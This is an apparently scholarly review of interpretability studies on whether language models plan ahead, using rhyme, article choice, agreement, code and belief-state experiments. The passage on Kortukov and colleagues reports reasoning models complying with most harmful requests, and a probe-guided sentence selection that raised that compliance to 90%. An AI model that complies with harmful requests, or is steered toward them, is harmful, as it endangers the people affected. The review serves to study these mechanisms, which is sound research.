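One example is "Fury burns where calm once stayed," followed by "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". At the end of the first line, the model activates features for the end of a line of poetry and for the sound of "stayed". It then begins the second line with little sign of planning. About halfway through, it activates features for being near the end of a line, which direct attention to the earlier end-of-line features. Attention retrieves the sound stored there, and the model outputs "laid".

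Hanna and Ameisen tested the steps of this circuit separately:

- Strengthening the near-end features early in the second line made most models rhyme more than two words sooner than usual. Sometimes they kept on rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".
- Suppressing these features during the second line reduced successful rhymes to below 20% in the larger models, even though the test used only couplets that the models had originally rhymed.
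- Suppressing the end-of-line features in the first line had a similar effect, which fits the idea that attention uses them to find the rhyme.
- Redirecting the attention of just five heads away from the end of the first line also reduced rhyming, but less severely.

In a further experiment, researchers suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened features from a couplet with a different sound. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is fairly successful, given that the 14B model rhymes only about 60% of the time without intervention.

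Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, but the features represent parts of a sound, often with one feature for the vowel and another for the final consonant. The model might not represent the word "laid" anywhere until near the end of the second line. A model that improvised could sensibly use the same circuit, because it would also need to compute which sound to rhyme with.

### Small models and the word after the line break

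*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported that the planning site from the Haiku experiment also appears in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) revises this interpretation. In the earlier experiments, the prompt ended immediately before the rhyming word, and steering worked at the last token of the prompt. Steering at the line break had no effect.

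The second paper covers four models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Across three public transcoders, Jacopin reanalysed 444 combinations of a prompt and a word to inject. Steering had a detectable effect in 247 of them, and in all 247 it worked best at the last token. Steering with random features also worked best there, though the effects were much weaker. So a peak at that position mainly shows where it is easiest to influence the next word. The peak in Haiku can't have the same explanation, because several words separate the line break from the rhyme.

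Jacopin next gave the models a whole line to compose. The prompt was the first three lines of a four-line poem, and Jacopin steered the models at the line break that ended it. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin injected a feature for "around". The model began the fourth line with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, and in none without steering. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about." The ending still rhymes with the third line, which ended in "about".

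Steering at the line break strongly affected the next word but had no demonstrable effect on the rhyme. The number of lines ending in a rhyme for "around" rose slightly, from 21 to 38, but many of these merely repeated the injected word. The number of rhyming lines that didn't contain "around" fell from 17 to zero.

The choice of features could explain this result, so Jacopin also replaced the entire vector at the line break, in every layer, with one from another poem. The two poems were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Gemma 2 2B then used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect an effect if the replacement had redirected the rhyme in about 1.4% of lines. The vectors at the two line breaks differed,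 so some information about the preceding word had reached them.

Without patching, the model rhymed correctly in only 357 of the 1,260 lines. But if those rhymes had depended on the line break, patching it should have redirected the rhyme in far more than 11 lines. Jacopin's controls don't include patching the last word of the third line, which would have shown whether the method can redirect this model's rhymes from any position at all.

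*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, using the same carrot prompt. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." None of the circuits for the words before "habit" met the paper's two criteria for planning, and the paper's working hypothesis is that the model improvises.

### Why the results differ

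Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the experiments tested different positions. Every study of the last word found that changing it can change the rhyme, at least in models that rhyme reasonably well. The models do differ at the line break, where interventions work in Haiku, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B but have little or no effect in the others.

Model size alone doesn't explain this pattern, because Gemma2 9B uses the line break while the larger Gemma3 12B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B don't. Within the Gemma3 family, the effect is absent at 12B and strong at 27B, so size may matter in combination with something else about the models or their training.

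Tokenization is one possible explanation for the weak effect of steering at the line break in Qwen and Llama. Both models treat a comma followed by a line break as a single token, whereas Gemma uses separate tokens. But the example lines that Maar and colleagues print have no comma at the end, and steering was still weak in both models. Ma and Rui do not settle the cause.

Some negative results are also more informative than others. Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing back from a rhyme Haiku had already produced. Jacopin found features by checking which words they directly promote in the output. Haiku has both kinds, with a "rabbit" feature at the line break and a separate group for saying "rabbit" just before the end of the line. Jacopin's search mostly finds the second kind, so it is unsurprising that adding such a feature at the line break makes the model say the word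 immediately.

Jacopin's feature steering was also ineffective at the ends of earlier lines. But Ma and Rui changed the rhyme in 59% of lines by patching the last word of the first line in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The prompts differ, but this suggests that feature steering can fail at a position the rhyme depends on, so its failure at the line break is weak evidence about planning.

The patching results are harder to dismiss, because patching transfers everything at the line break, including features that nobody has identified. But patching could still miss a plan if the model chooses a word at the line break and later checks it against the sound of the first line. If the patched-in word fails the check, the model might replace it. Other models might do this, but Haiku evidently doesn't always, since it kept "green" in a poem that called for a rhyme with "light".

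### A changed plan or a changed input?

Steering at the last word of the first line may change the model's representation of that word rather than a plan for the rhyme. The second line has to rhyme with that word, so this alone could change how the second line ends. In one of Ma and Rui's examples, the first line ends in "dark". They replaced the vector there, immediately after the first layer, with one from a version ending in "night", and the model ended its second line in "light". At such an early layer, the vector probably represents little more than which word is there. The patch is therefore close to editing the prompt, and the effect of an edited prompt isn't evidence of planning.

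An improvising model would react in the same way. At the end of the second line, it would read "night" from the earlier position and output a word that rhymes with it. Changing the earlier position would therefore predictably change the later word even if the earlier position held no planning representation, contrary to what Maar and colleagues reason.

The steering vectors seem to represent a sound rather than a particular word. Each is an average over many first lines, and Maar and colleagues checked that words in the same rhyme family usually don't share a final token. This is a good answer to the suspicion that steering just swaps one token for another. But the sound belongs to the last word of the first line, and a model that improvises its rhyme needs that information too.

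Steering often changes words in the middle of the second line, which should stay the same if the model chooses its rhyme only at the end of the line. This would be evidence of planning even if steering had altered the input, because the model would then be planning for the altered rhyme. The evidence is mixed on whether the new words prepare for the rhyme.

The results at the line break also avoid the most direct version of the objection. The line break has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme there must have come from an earlier position. In the two Gemma models, attention moves this information to the line break before the second line begins, and the model later uses it. This is preparation in a meaningful sense, but the line break could still encode only that the line should end in a rhyme for "night", and the model could choose the word later.

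To show that a model has chosen a word, an experiment has to change the word while keeping the required sound the same. The Haiku experiment did this by suppressing "rabbit". Haiku then used "habit" instead, although the first line still ended in "grab it". The "green" injections support the same conclusion. Haiku usually ended the line in "green" itself, but if the injections had only changed the required sound, it should often have used other words that rhyme with "green".

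Maar and colleagues tried something similar with two Gemma models. After "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", the second line could end in either "light" or "night". They made steering vectors from first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, and applied the vectors at the line break. This changed the probability of a word by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, less than they achieved when steering between rhyme families.

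The result for the larger model is the best evidence so far that an open model begins to settle on a particular rhyming word at the line break. It comes from a single test line, and only a handful of first lines were suggestive enough to use for the vectors. A first line that suggests "night" probably also suggests darkness, so the vector may have changed the subject of the second line and made "night" a better fit at the end of the line. Maar and colleagues think that planning for specific words may emerge as models get larger, and that this kind of steering might work better in larger models such as Haiku.

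## Does a word held in advance change the words before it?

A language model can adapt what it writes to suit a word it hasn't written yet, but most of the clear examples span only a word or two. For instance, Qwen3 14B writes "an" instead of "a" partly because it already represents "accountant". It is less clear whether models shape a whole line of verse to suit its rhyme, because two teams measured this differently and got different answers.

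### A memory or a plan

Many of the rhyme experiments, including those by Ma and Rui, measured only how the second line ended. A model could pass such a test by storing a sound before the line begins and not using it until the end. The stored sound would then be a memory rather than a plan, because a plan would also shape the words leading up to the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen require backward planning, meaning that a word held in advance must influence the words before it. In their example about the capital of Texas, holding "Austin" in advance doesn't meet this requirement, because the model would write "is" before it in any case.

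Maar and colleagues define planning slightly differently. They say a model plans backward whenever it uses the stored representation to generate the words leading up to the target, and that the planning is successful if those words make the target more likely. Suppose that changing the stored rhyme also changes the middle of the line, but the new words suit the new rhyme no better than the old ones. This would be unsuccessful backward planning under Maar and colleagues' definitions, but not planning at all under Hanna and Ameisen's.

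Words can also fit a later word without having been chosen to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen had models continue children's stories with a sentence that introduces an animal, and one continuation had "a small, curious fox" run into a garage. Many animals are small and curious, so these words are weak evidence that the model was planning to write "fox". In some models, probes could predict the animal fairly well from activations at the end of the prompt. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced all the activations there with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the models switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. There was therefore little sign that the models had planned the animal in advance or chosen the earlier words to fit it.

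### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Grammar allows a cleaner test, because some words determine the form of the word before them. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models one completed example and then a description such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should continue with "an accountant". Of the 458 descriptions, 105 required "an" and the rest "a".

All the models wrote "a" in over 80% of the cases that called for it. The 0.6B and 1.7B models also wrote "a" in the cases that called for "an". The share of correct "an" answers rose steadily through the 4B and 8B models and passed 80% at 14B.

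When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, even the smallest models usually produced the expected noun. So they could work out "accountant" after reading "an", but they may not have done so in time to choose the article.

In the 14B model's attribution graphs, features for "accountant" are active at "is", where the model predicts the article. They activate other features that promote "an". Similar features fire on the word "accountant" in ordinary text, so the features in the graphs seem to represent the word itself and not specifically a plan to use it.

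To test whether the noun features affect the article, Hanna and Ameisen removed them when a model had chosen correctly and multiplied them by five when it had chosen wrongly. Where "an" was correct, removal made it less likely and amplification made it much more likely. Neither had much effect where "a" was correct. This makes sense if "a" is the default, since the model would then need information about the noun mainly to choose "an". Amplifying randomly chosen features did not help.

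Amplification also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they already have some connection from the noun to its article. When they wrongly wrote "a", far fewer noun features were active than when they correctly wrote "an". Their mistakes therefore seem to come at least partly from not activating the noun features early enough.

Noun features such as "accountant" affect the choice of article mostly through intermediate features, including the ones that promote "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation. The "accountant" feature might also directly raise the probability of "an", much as a feature for "Paris" might also raise the probability of "France". Together with a general mechanism that promotes both articles, this would be enough to choose the right one. They changed the noun features while holding the model's other features fixed, so that only the direct effect on the output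 remained. Removing the noun features then did much less damage, and amplifying them hurt as often as it helped.

The experiment is good evidence of backward planning. But like Kim and Lee's work on articles, it provides little evidence about computing for later positions, because the next token depends on the noun.

### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

One could object that the model treats "an accountant" as a single expression that spans several tokens. Writing "an" would then only be starting that expression, as writing "New" starts "New York", and people wouldn't usually call that planning.

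Hanna and Ameisen reply with a task in which the verb must agree with a number that comes after it. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model should write "is" and then "1". If more than one dog remained, the verb would have to be "are". It is much less plausible that a model stores "is 1 dog left" as a single expression.

The results were similar. All the models could write "are", but when the answer called for "is", the two smallest failed and the 4B model did slightly worse than chance. Models of 8B and larger got these cases right every time. Removing the features for the number made "is" less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. Direct effects again accounted for only part of these changes.

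The small models can do the subtraction. Given the wrong verb, they still produce the right number, as in "there are 1 dog". The 14B and 32B models often change the number to agree with the verb instead. The small models seem either to work out the number only after writing the verb, or to work it out earlier without using it to choose the verb.

This reply is fairly convincing, though the model only has to look one word past the verb. The ability doesn't carry over to every kind of agreement. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, the models chose the less frequent "la" correctly at most 60% of the time. Few noun features were active, and changing them had little effect.

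The results were better in Chinese, which requires a measure word between a number and a noun, similar to "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Hanna and Ameisen swapped noun features between ten sentences and got the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases. Direct effects alone achieved about half as much, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. They conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with cases that are common and matter most to the training loss, and do not have one general planning mechanism.

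### Articles and verbs in answers to questions

Maar and colleagues found shifts in articles across all 23 of their models. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and built steering vectors from questions that suggest one noun or the other. Steering near the end of a question made the target noun more common in the answers and shifted the article towards the one that noun takes. For example, steering from "elephant" towards "whale" produced fewer answers with "an" and more with "a".

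However, the vector might have changed the article directly rather than through the noun. Questions about elephants lead to "an" and questions about whales lead to "a", so the difference between their activations could include a direction for the article.

A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B shows that something like this can happen. Maar and colleagues asked questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and started the answer with "Now there". The correct answer was always 1 or 3. When they steered the model from 1 towards 3, the verb changed to "are" in 52.8% of cases, but the number never changed to 3.

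Steering from 3 towards 1 looks more like planning. It changed the verb to "is" in 9.4% of cases and the number to 1 in 9.0%. For the question about the keys, these figures were 93% and 58%. To test whether the model wrote "1" only because it had already written "is", Maar and colleagues added "is" to the prompt without steering. The model never answered 1, so the vector must have carried some information about the answer as well as the verb.

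This doesn't show that the answer determined the verb, because the vector could have changed each separately. Each answer also had only ten test questions, so the question about the keys could account for nearly all the changes to "is". The experiments on Qwen3 are stronger evidence because they change features for the noun or number and check how the effect reaches the article or verb.

### Does the line suit its rhyme?

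A line of verse gives a model more room to prepare. To find out whether it does, Maar and colleagues take a second line that the model has written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and remove its last word. They also remove the first line, which would otherwise tell the model which rhyme to use. The model then fills in the missing word. If $c$ is what remains of the second line and $F$ is the family of words that rhyme with the first line, the measure is

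$$P(w \in F \mid c)$$

where $w$ is the new last word. They call this the regeneration rate. If the model had ignored the rhyme until the last word, $c$ should not favour $F$. Maar and colleagues estimated chance from how often words from the other rhyme families appeared, and all 23 models did better than that.

The poem's subject could produce part of this result. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about darkness, and a second line on the same subject may lead to "light" or "night" even if the model hasn't computed the rhyme in advance. Steering partly tests this, because it changes the rhyme but not the first line. The steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs, which the subject of the first line can't explain. But the steering vectors could also carry some subject matter.

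Hanna and Ameisen also changed the rhyme at the end of the first line, using features for its sound, and let Qwen3 write a new second line. They removed the last word from both the new line, $c'$, and the original line, $c$. With the model still steered towards the new rhyme family $F'$, they compared

$$P_{F'}(w \in F' \mid \text{first line}, c') \quad \text{with} \quad P_{F'}(w \in F' \mid \text{first line}, c)$$

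The two rates were about equal, although a line written for the new rhyme should make that rhyme easier to reach. Without steering, the models still completed the new lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Steering changed the wording but didn't make it suit the new rhyme any better. In the 8B and 14B models, steered lines departed from the originals sooner than lines that differed only through random sampling.

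Both teams tested Qwen3 models, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement. The regeneration rate measures whether the words of a line point towards the rhyme on their own. Hanna and Ameisen measure whether those words still help when the first line is in the model's context and an intervention is already pushing the model towards the new rhyme. A slight hint in the wording could raise the first measure above chance without visibly changing the second.

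Hanna and Ameisen's steering also failed to produce the new rhyme more than half the time. Many of the steered lines may never have been heading for that rhyme, which would make any sign of preparation harder to detect.

The regeneration results therefore support the claim that a line usually contains some trace of its coming rhyme. The Qwen3 results count against the stronger claim that the model composes the whole line around that rhyme. Both sets of results could be right if models prepare only the last few words to fit the rhyme.

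In Gemma2 9B, a planned rhyme seems to affect the words before it. After "And stood for years, enduring", the model normally gives "every trick" a higher probability than "sun and rain". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards rhymes with "pain", that order reversed, so the steering affected a word two places before the rhyme. Two attention heads that read the end of the first line accounted for 89% of the shift in this couplet and between 59% and 93% across the four couplets tested. These heads attended to the first line throughout, but they mostly affected predictions towards the end of the second line.

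Claude 3.5 Haiku provides a better example of a word that shapes the words before it. Maar and colleagues recount that suppressing "rabbit" changed "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to "His hunger was a powerful habit". The phrase "like a starving" leads up to an animal and would be odd before "habit".

Evidence from a larger model is similar but less conclusive. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, took a written explanation of Claude Opus 4.6's activation at the line break and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They converted the original and edited explanations back into activations and steered the model with the difference. One line then ended in "a ferocious mouse". But "starving" would describe a mouse just as well as "ferocious",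 so the new adjective doesn't show that the model adapted the line to its new ending. Steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

### Steering towards a word in a story

While studying couplets, Hanna and Ameisen noticed that Qwen3 14B sometimes activates a feature for a word slightly before writing it. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model finished the phrase "in the night". They suspected that such features help set up short phrases, so they tested them on the openings of children's stories, where the model had no particular reason to use those words.

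In one story, a girl sees a cat and starts to follow it. When the "night" feature was amplified, the model instead wrote that the girl "saw a cat in the night". Amplifying a "dream" feature led to phrases such as "had a recurring dream". In both cases, the model added words that lead naturally to the target word.

Hanna and Ameisen checked whether each continuation contained the word, stayed coherent up to the word, and adapted the preceding text to fit it. Larger models were better at producing the word and at adapting the text before it. But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of continuations met all three requirements. Strong steering often made the model insert the word where it didn't belong or repeat it.

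The objection about single units is harder to dismiss here than in the verb task. Hanna and Ameisen themselves suggest that these features may work by promoting familiar phrases that end in the target word. "In the night" is a common phrase, and a model could begin it without working backwards from "night". The features also appeared in only a small minority of the couplets.

Hanna and Ameisen also used the features from the article task to steer stories. The models often wrote the intended noun but much less often put "a" or "an" before it. A feature can therefore be better at producing a word than at changing the words before it.

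### Planning and improvising in code

Writing a program often requires preparing for something that comes several tokens later. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* tested the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B on 60 short Python exercises that the model could solve. To count as planning, a feature had to promote a particular future token. Suppressing the feature also had to change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the future token from the program.

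The method found planning in 13 exercises and improvisation in 11, and left the other 36 unclassified. It set aside cases where the future token already appeared in the prompt or where suppression produced nonsense. The model sometimes planned one token and improvised another within the same program.

In one exercise, the model had to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. It began its solution with `digits` and then sorted the list. Just before it wrote `digits`, a feature in layer 17 promoted "sort". Suppressing that feature made the model start with `max_num` instead, and its program never sorted the digits and failed its tests. The model apparently wrote `digits` because it was going to sort them.

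Another example is less persuasive. The model had to calculate a tetrahedral number, whose formula is $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. The paper traces the plan to write the "2" in this formula back to a first-layer feature at the word "find", near the start of the instructions. At that point the model had almost certainly not yet read which number it had to find, and attention can't reach later words. Suppressing the feature made the model stop using the formula, but this may be because it changed how the model read the instructions.

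The criteria allow this because they require the program to change, but not that the original tokens made the target more likely. They are therefore closer to Maar and colleagues' basic definition of backward planning than to their definition of successful planning. Some of the 13 cases may be real plans, but the count is too uncertain to show how often the model plans when writing code.

### Model size and instruction tuning

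Larger models generally did better on these tests. In Qwen3, forward planning improved before backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest this is because, to plan backward, a model has to represent the target and also learn how to prepare for it in each kind of context. Choosing "an" for "accountant" and leading up to a rhyme require different mechanisms, so a model may first learn simpler ways to reduce its loss.

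Instruction tuning has a less consistent effect. Maar and colleagues found that tuned models generally rhymed better and scored higher on their measures of planning. But among the Qwen3 models, the base versions were slightly better at choosing "an", while the tuned versions were much better at choosing "is" in the subtraction problems. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to the training data, since the article task resembles ordinary text and instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics.

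The base version of Gemma 2 2B solved all 11 coding exercises in which the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 in which it had planned. The planned exercises may have been harder. But the base model also showed signs of planning, sometimes for the wrong token. In the tetrahedral exercise, it had features for both the "2" in the correct formula and a minus sign that belonged to an incorrect one. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula.

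## Do networks compute continuations they never produce?

Networks often carry information about continuations they don't produce. Small transformers trained on simple random processes track differences that matter only for later tokens, and a transformer that finds one path through a graph also seems to carry information about another path. There is much less evidence that language models compute complete alternatives and keep them available for use.

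At the line break in the carrot couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku has active features for both "rabbit" and "habit", though only one of them can end the line. When several futures seem to be present at once, there are at least three possible explanations:

- The alternatives compete. Each affects the current choice, and weakening one favours the other, as with the two equally good routes in Sokoban and perhaps the alternative lines in chess.
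- The network keeps an alternative in reserve. The alternative has no effect on the current output, but the network uses it if the text takes a different turn.
- The network is merely uncertain. Its activations reveal which outcomes are likely, although it hasn't worked out any of them. A feature for "this sum is easy to get wrong", for instance, might let a probe predict a spread of answers.

### Same next token, different futures

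A good predictor sometimes has to remember things that make no difference to the next token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that outputs 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle forever. Suppose a predictor knows this rule but doesn't know where in the cycle it starts reading.

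| Tokens so far | Next token | If the next token is 0, the one after it is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 |
| 1 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 |

After "0 1", the random bit must come next, because a random 0 would have been followed by another 0. After "1 0", the 0 could be either the random bit or the start of a new cycle. "0 1" and "1 0" therefore give the same probabilities for the next token, but different predictions for the token after it. A predictor that didn't retain which pair came first would incur a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on a token it could have predicted with certainty.

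The predictor's belief state is its probability distribution over the steps the process might take next. Write it as $(p_0, p_1, p_R)$, for the fixed 0, the fixed 1 and the random bit. It is $(0, 0, 1)$ after "0 1" and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ after "1 0". The probability that the next token is 0 is

$$P(0) = p_0 + \tfrac12\, p_R$$

which is one half in both cases. The difference between the two belief states is therefore a next-token-useless feature. *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026), which studies how further training changes belief states, calls a direction next-token-invisible if it affects neither the next-token probabilities nor the reward the model is trained to earn.

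A transformer may not need to store this difference, because it can attend to the earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues therefore treat it as a hypothesis that a transformer trained on such a process will represent the belief states.

Even a perfect belief state need not contain worked-out continuations. After "1 0", it consists of three numbers from which the predictor can calculate the probability of any later sequence.

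### Belief states in small transformers

To test the hypothesis, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process that outputs two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. Once a predictor knows where it is in the cycle, the first bit doesn't help it predict the second but is needed to predict the third. The process has 36 possible belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities.

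They fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the correct belief state. It worked well when they combined activations from all layers, but not with any single layer. Distances between the recovered belief states matched the true distances closely ($R^2 = 0.95$), whereas differences in next-token probabilities explained them poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). The map was fitted to reproduce belief states, which makes the contrast between these figures less informative. The more important result is that the map could separate histories with the same next-token probabilities.

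The last layer represented the belief states poorly, as expected, since later positions can't read its output. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) argues that next-token loss mainly makes the representations of histories with the same next-step prediction more similar. In earlier layers, the losses at later positions can counteract this.

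A linear map can also recover belief states from transformers that haven't been trained. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) recovered belief states from trained transformers with an $R^2$ between 0.78 and 0.93, but found no reliable advantage over untrained ones. A baseline that used only the last four tokens did about as well or better. Random weights still carry information about recent tokens forward, and those tokens may largely determine the belief state. In Shai and colleagues' experiments, the linear map became more accurate as the transformer's loss fell, which suggests that training contributed. But Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the transformer uses the belief states.

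When there are many independent unknowns, a list of every combination quickly becomes too long to be practical. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five processes with three hidden states each, which gives 243 joint states. Representing any possible belief about the joint state would take 242 dimensions, whereas separate beliefs about the five processes need only ten, and the trained transformer used about ten. In this experiment, at least, the network represented the possibilities for each process without listing every combination. But each belief about these processes corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether the network stores anything only for later tokens.

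### Belief states in language models

Language models can form similar representations of processes they have never seen. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 random processes. The models learned to predict the letters from the text alone, and linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered the belief states more accurately than one could from the true next-token probabilities. The activations therefore contained information that predicting the next token didn't require.

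Balcells and colleagues then changed the represented belief state at the last ten positions. The models' predictions shifted towards those implied by the new belief state, while inserting a random belief state did not produce this shift. But a belief state includes the next-token probabilities, and these alone could explain the whole effect.

They therefore also steered along directions that leave the next-token probabilities unchanged. Probes could detect the change in later layers, but the study leaves open whether the change affects predictions beyond the current token. Without evidence that it does, we can't say that the models keep this extra information for later use.

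### The path a network doesn't take

*Internal Planning in Language Models* looked for alternatives more directly, using a task with two correct answers. A transformer with the architecture of GPT-3 Small read the edges of a graph in random order and had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. If the edges include 1–9, 9–5, 5–2, 1–3, 3–7 and 7–2, "1 9 5 2" and "1 3 7 2" are both correct. Each graph also contained a decoy path of the same length that led somewhere else. The three paths shared no intermediate nodes.

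The researchers wanted to know whether the activations at the end of the prompt contained more information about the unchosen correct path than about the decoy. They trained an autoencoder to compress all the activations from the prompt into a single code. For short paths, this reduced about 590,000 numbers to one of 256 codes. Using a code $A$ for the prompt and a code $B$ for a path, they counted how often each pair occurred and estimated the mutual information,

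$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

which measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. They used only graphs that the network solved correctly, and divided the information about the unchosen path by the information about the decoy:

| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
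| Next token only | 7.60 | 0.92 | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Several tokens at once | 6.29 | 0.88 | 1.82 | 0.85 |

All four ratios are above one, so the activations were more informative about the unchosen correct path. Training on several tokens at once raised the ratio for long paths but lowered it for short ones, and the paper finds no consistent difference between the two training methods. The drop from short to long paths is hard to interpret because the researchers compressed each short path into one code but, for long paths, averaged the information about individual nodes.

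A network that works backwards from the goal would reach both correct paths but not the decoy, so it plausibly represents both before choosing one. In a related measurement consistent with this, the prompt activations on short paths were more informative about the network's state when it wrote the second intermediate node than when it wrote the first. By contrast, in a task of continuing sentences from an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens.

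However, the ratio could also exceed one if the network represented only the path it chose. Suppose it always picks the correct path whose first node has the lower number. If it chooses a path starting with 12, the unchosen correct path must start with a higher number, whereas the decoy could start with a lower one. Knowing the chosen path would then reveal more about the unchosen correct path than about the decoy. Keeping the paths separate doesn't prevent this, but comparing graphs with the same chosen path would.

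Mutual information also can't distinguish competition from a reserve, or show that the network uses the alternative. The paper does not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. To test for a reserve, researchers could force the network to begin the alternative and check whether removing the stored information makes the network fail.

### Reading the possible outcomes partway through an answer

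Researchers can't list the correct continuations of ordinary text in advance, but they can sample them. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced a method that substitutes other likely tokens at each position in an answer and lets the model finish many times from there. This gives a distribution over final answers at each position. In GPT-3.5, a single token sometimes changed this distribution abruptly.

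Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, compared these distributions with the activations of Llama 3.2 3B. In one example, the model had to work out the profit or loss on a book. The correct answer was a 3% profit, but the model wrote that it would "calculate the loss", and after the word "loss" it nearly always concluded there was a 3% loss. Steering it towards the correct answer worked fairly well before that word and hardly at all afterwards. Across the token positions they tested, steering success correlated moderately ($R = 0.57$) with the probability that the model would give the target answer without steering.

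This shows when steering can still change the answer, but not that the model represents the other answer. The text before "loss" is compatible with either answer, so steering should be easier there even if the model has not yet computed anything about the profit.

Zur and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict the whole distribution of answers. To test how well the text alone predicts this distribution, they trained the same kind of probe on activations from a different model, Gemma 2 2B, as it read Llama's answer. The error, measured by KL divergence, was 0.11 with Llama's activations and 0.19 with Gemma's. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85, so Gemma's activations reduced the error by about nine tenths as much as Llama's did.

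The remaining difference may reflect something specific to Llama, or Gemma may represent the text less well. The probe results come from only ten questions, and the validation used held-out tokens, whose neighbours probably had similar distributions. The probes therefore seem to detect mostly uncertainty that any capable reader of the text could estimate.

A much larger study supports the same conclusion. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) trained networks on up to 500,000 prompts to predict a model's average activation over its answer before the model began generating it. Some of these networks also predicted how much the answers would vary. For Qwen3.5 9B, the better one ranked prompts by this variation with a correlation of 0.83. But when they predicted Qwen3.5's average answer activations from the prompt activations of an older model, Qwen2.5 7B, the results were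 only slightly worse. The older model's activations can't contain alternatives that Qwen3.5 computed, so the shared information is more likely to concern the prompt and the kinds of answer it usually receives.

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied choices such as whether to comply with a harmful request. They stopped four reasoning models after each sentence and sampled ten continuations to estimate the probability of each behaviour. Linear probes predicted the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy. Probes trained to recognise the behaviour in finished answers were much less accurate at this task, so a representation of behaviour that has already occurred is a poor predictor of future behaviour.

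Kortukov and colleagues then had the models generate several candidate sentences at each step and used a probe to choose among them. One model normally complied with 70% of harmful requests, but this fell to 29% when they used the probe to select against compliance and rose to 90% when they used it to select for compliance. This method changes the text and leaves the activations alone, so it doesn't test whether the model uses the features behind the probe's predictions, which they describe as capturing the model's intentions. A sentence that begins to question a request makes refusal more likely even if the model had not represented a refusal in advance.

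## What do interpretability methods report about a feature that is present but unused?

A transformer can compute a feature for later positions that never use it. Probes and sparse autoencoders will still find the feature. Ablation and attribution graphs will usually miss it, while patching and steering can make it look used when it isn't. Each method measures something real, but most don't measure whether the model uses the feature.

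### One sine, needed 9.6% of the time

The sine task from Wu and colleagues is a good test case because we know what the network has to compute and when it matters. When the flag has a 1% chance of coming up at each position, the chance that any of the next ten positions needs $\sin(10x_n)$ is only

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.096$$

but the network computes it every time.

Suppose a researcher replaces the stored sine with its average value, zero. The effects described here are calculated from the pre-caching algorithm, not measured. The output at position $n$ stays the same because it doesn't depend on the sine. At a later position where the flag is set, the sum is wrong by $\sin(10x_n)$, whose square averages one half. For errors this small, the Huber loss is half the squared error, so it rises by 0.25 on average if the sum was otherwise correct.

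| Prediction | Average increase in loss |
|---|---|
| At position $n$ | 0 |
| At one of the next ten positions, over all sequences | 0.0025 |
| At one of the next ten positions, when its flag comes up | 0.25 |

The ordinary network's loss on these sums was about 0.096, so losing one sine out of ten would more than triple it. But a researcher who removed the sine in ten random sequences would have a 37% chance of seeing no effect in any of them, and could then easily conclude that the feature does nothing.

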